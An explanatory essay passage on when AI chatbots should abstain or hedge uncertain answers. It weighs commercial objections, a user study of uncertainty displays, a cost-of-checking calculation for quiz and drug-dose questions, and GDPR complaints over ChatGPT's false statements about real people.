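In an article on ScienceAlert, Wei Xing makes the commercial case against abstention. He estimates that a chatbot would need to decline 30% of queries and calls this a conservative figure based on the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, but their paper includes no such estimate.

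OpenAI's figures for real conversations suggest a lower rate. With browsing on, 4.8% of GPT-5's responses contained a major error. If a system withheld all of these, plus three good responses for every bad one, it would decline about 19% of requests. That is still a lot, but the estimate assumes that the system withholds a whole response because of one error. The high abstention rates of some current models don't show what users will tolerate either, because those rates come from tests with much harder questions than people usually ask.

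Xing's evidence about users comes from the air-quality display. People engaged with it less when it flagged uncertain readings, even though some of its confident readings turned out to be wrong. The incentive he describes is plausible, although glancing at a pollution display is not much like asking a chatbot a question. Users notice a refusal at once but may never discover a confident falsehood, so a company will see the drawbacks of abstaining sooner than the benefits.

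He also argues that estimating uncertainty takes too much computation for a consumer product, though he thinks the extra computation is justified in areas such as medical diagnosis and financial trading. This objection is strong against asking a model every question 20 times, but weak against methods that need less computation, such as a probe or the training method of Eikema and colleagues.

### Hedging only the doubtful part

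Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users want decisive answers and find constant hedging irritating. They reply that their proposal isn't meant for creative work, and that in a long answer the model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain. A short biography of Adam Kalai, for instance, could state his employer plainly and hedge only his birthday. This would remove much of the irritation if readers use the flags well.

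The closest test so far had discouraging results. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. People could follow links in the answer or search the web.

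Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step didn't change agreement, but it made people check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. A single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without affecting their agreement with the AI. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

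So marking the doubtful part can backfire, perhaps because people treat a detailed display as a substitute for checking. But these flags differed somewhat from the kind Yona and colleagues have in mind. The shading came from token probabilities, so some of the red words may have reflected uncertainty about wording rather than facts. The step scores came from the model's own ratings, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers for which the ratings were good. A fairer test would flag only facts on which the model's answers contradict each other.

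Villavicencio and colleagues also had less over-reliance to correct. Without uncertainty information, their participants accepted 52% of the wrong answers, compared with 67% in Kim's study. The two studies recruited people differently and used different answers, so this doesn't prove that people have become more sceptical, though several participants said they checked because earlier chatbots had misled them.

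### A drug dose and a quiz question

Whether a reader should act on an answer depends on what a mistake would cost and what it would cost to check. Suppose that looking something up always gives the right answer. Then it is worth acting without checking only if the chance of error is below

cost of checking ÷ cost of a mistake

This ratio is the acceptable error rate. (It gives the same threshold as L/(1 + L), with looking the answer up as the alternative to using it.)

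Suppose a quiz player would spend 20p worth of time looking up an answer, and a wrong answer would cause her 50p worth of embarrassment. Her acceptable error rate is then 40%. Now suppose a nurse needs a drug dose. Looking it up in the hospital's reference book takes £2 worth of time, and a wrong dose does £2,000 of harm on average, so the acceptable error rate is 0.1%.

Both use the model from the earlier example, which gives 1,000 answers: 400 at 95% confidence, 300 at 75% and 300 at 50%. These are the total costs of checking and mistakes:

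| What the reader does | Quiz | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every answer | £122.50 | £490,000 |
| Checks only the 50% group | £107.50 | £190,600 |
| Checks the 50% and 75% groups | £130.00 | £41,200 |
| Checks every answer | £200.00 | £2,000 |

Accurate hedges help the quiz player a little, saving her £15 compared with trusting every answer. They don't help the nurse, because even the model's most confident answers are wrong 50 times as often as she can accept. With these three groups, hedges change the best decision only if the acceptable error rate is between 5% and 50%. Accurate hedges are therefore most useful when the stakes are moderate. For drug doses, the model would need far better knowledge or a reliable source.

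Searching may be better than hedging even for the quiz. If a search cost 1p and left 5% of the answers wrong, searching every time would cost £35 in total. Hedging would still be useful for questions the search didn't settle. If the quiz bans searching and doesn't penalise wrong answers, the player should give the model's best guess, however doubtful.

The table also assumes that readers always check when they should. Suppose the model hedges all 1,000 doses and nurses check 90% of them, skipping the rest at random. About 25 wrong doses would get through, and the cost would be around £51,000. If the model gave no dose and sent the nurses to the reference book, the cost would be £2,000. Some lapses seem likely, because Kim's participants often gave the AI's wrong answer even when it was hedged. For doses, the model should therefore copy the figure from an approved reference and link to it,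 and give no figure if it can't find one.

Someone also has to be responsible for the check. A hospital knows who uses its system, so it can set stricter rules than the provider of a general chatbot can. Since detailed confidence scores made people check less in Villavicencio's study, the hospital shouldn't leave each user to decide whether to check. It could require a pharmacist to compare every dose with the reference book, including doses the model gives with high confidence, and let staff use their own judgement for questions where a mistake would do little harm.

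### Errors about other people

These calculations include only the effects on the person asking and those in her care. A false statement can also harm the person it describes, who may never see the answer or its hedge. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, has relied on these rules in complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024, it told Austria's regulator that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birthday for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. In March 2025, it complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children in an answer that also included correct details about his family and home town.

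noyb argues that a disclaimer doesn't excuse such errors. A task force of European data protection authorities took a similar view in May 2024, writing that warnings about ChatGPT's reliability were helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy requirement. The complaints themselves are allegations, not rulings, and they concern plain falsehoods, so they leave open how the law would treat a specific hedge such as "possibly 15 June, but I'm not sure". A model that declines to guess a stranger's birthday avoids the problem.
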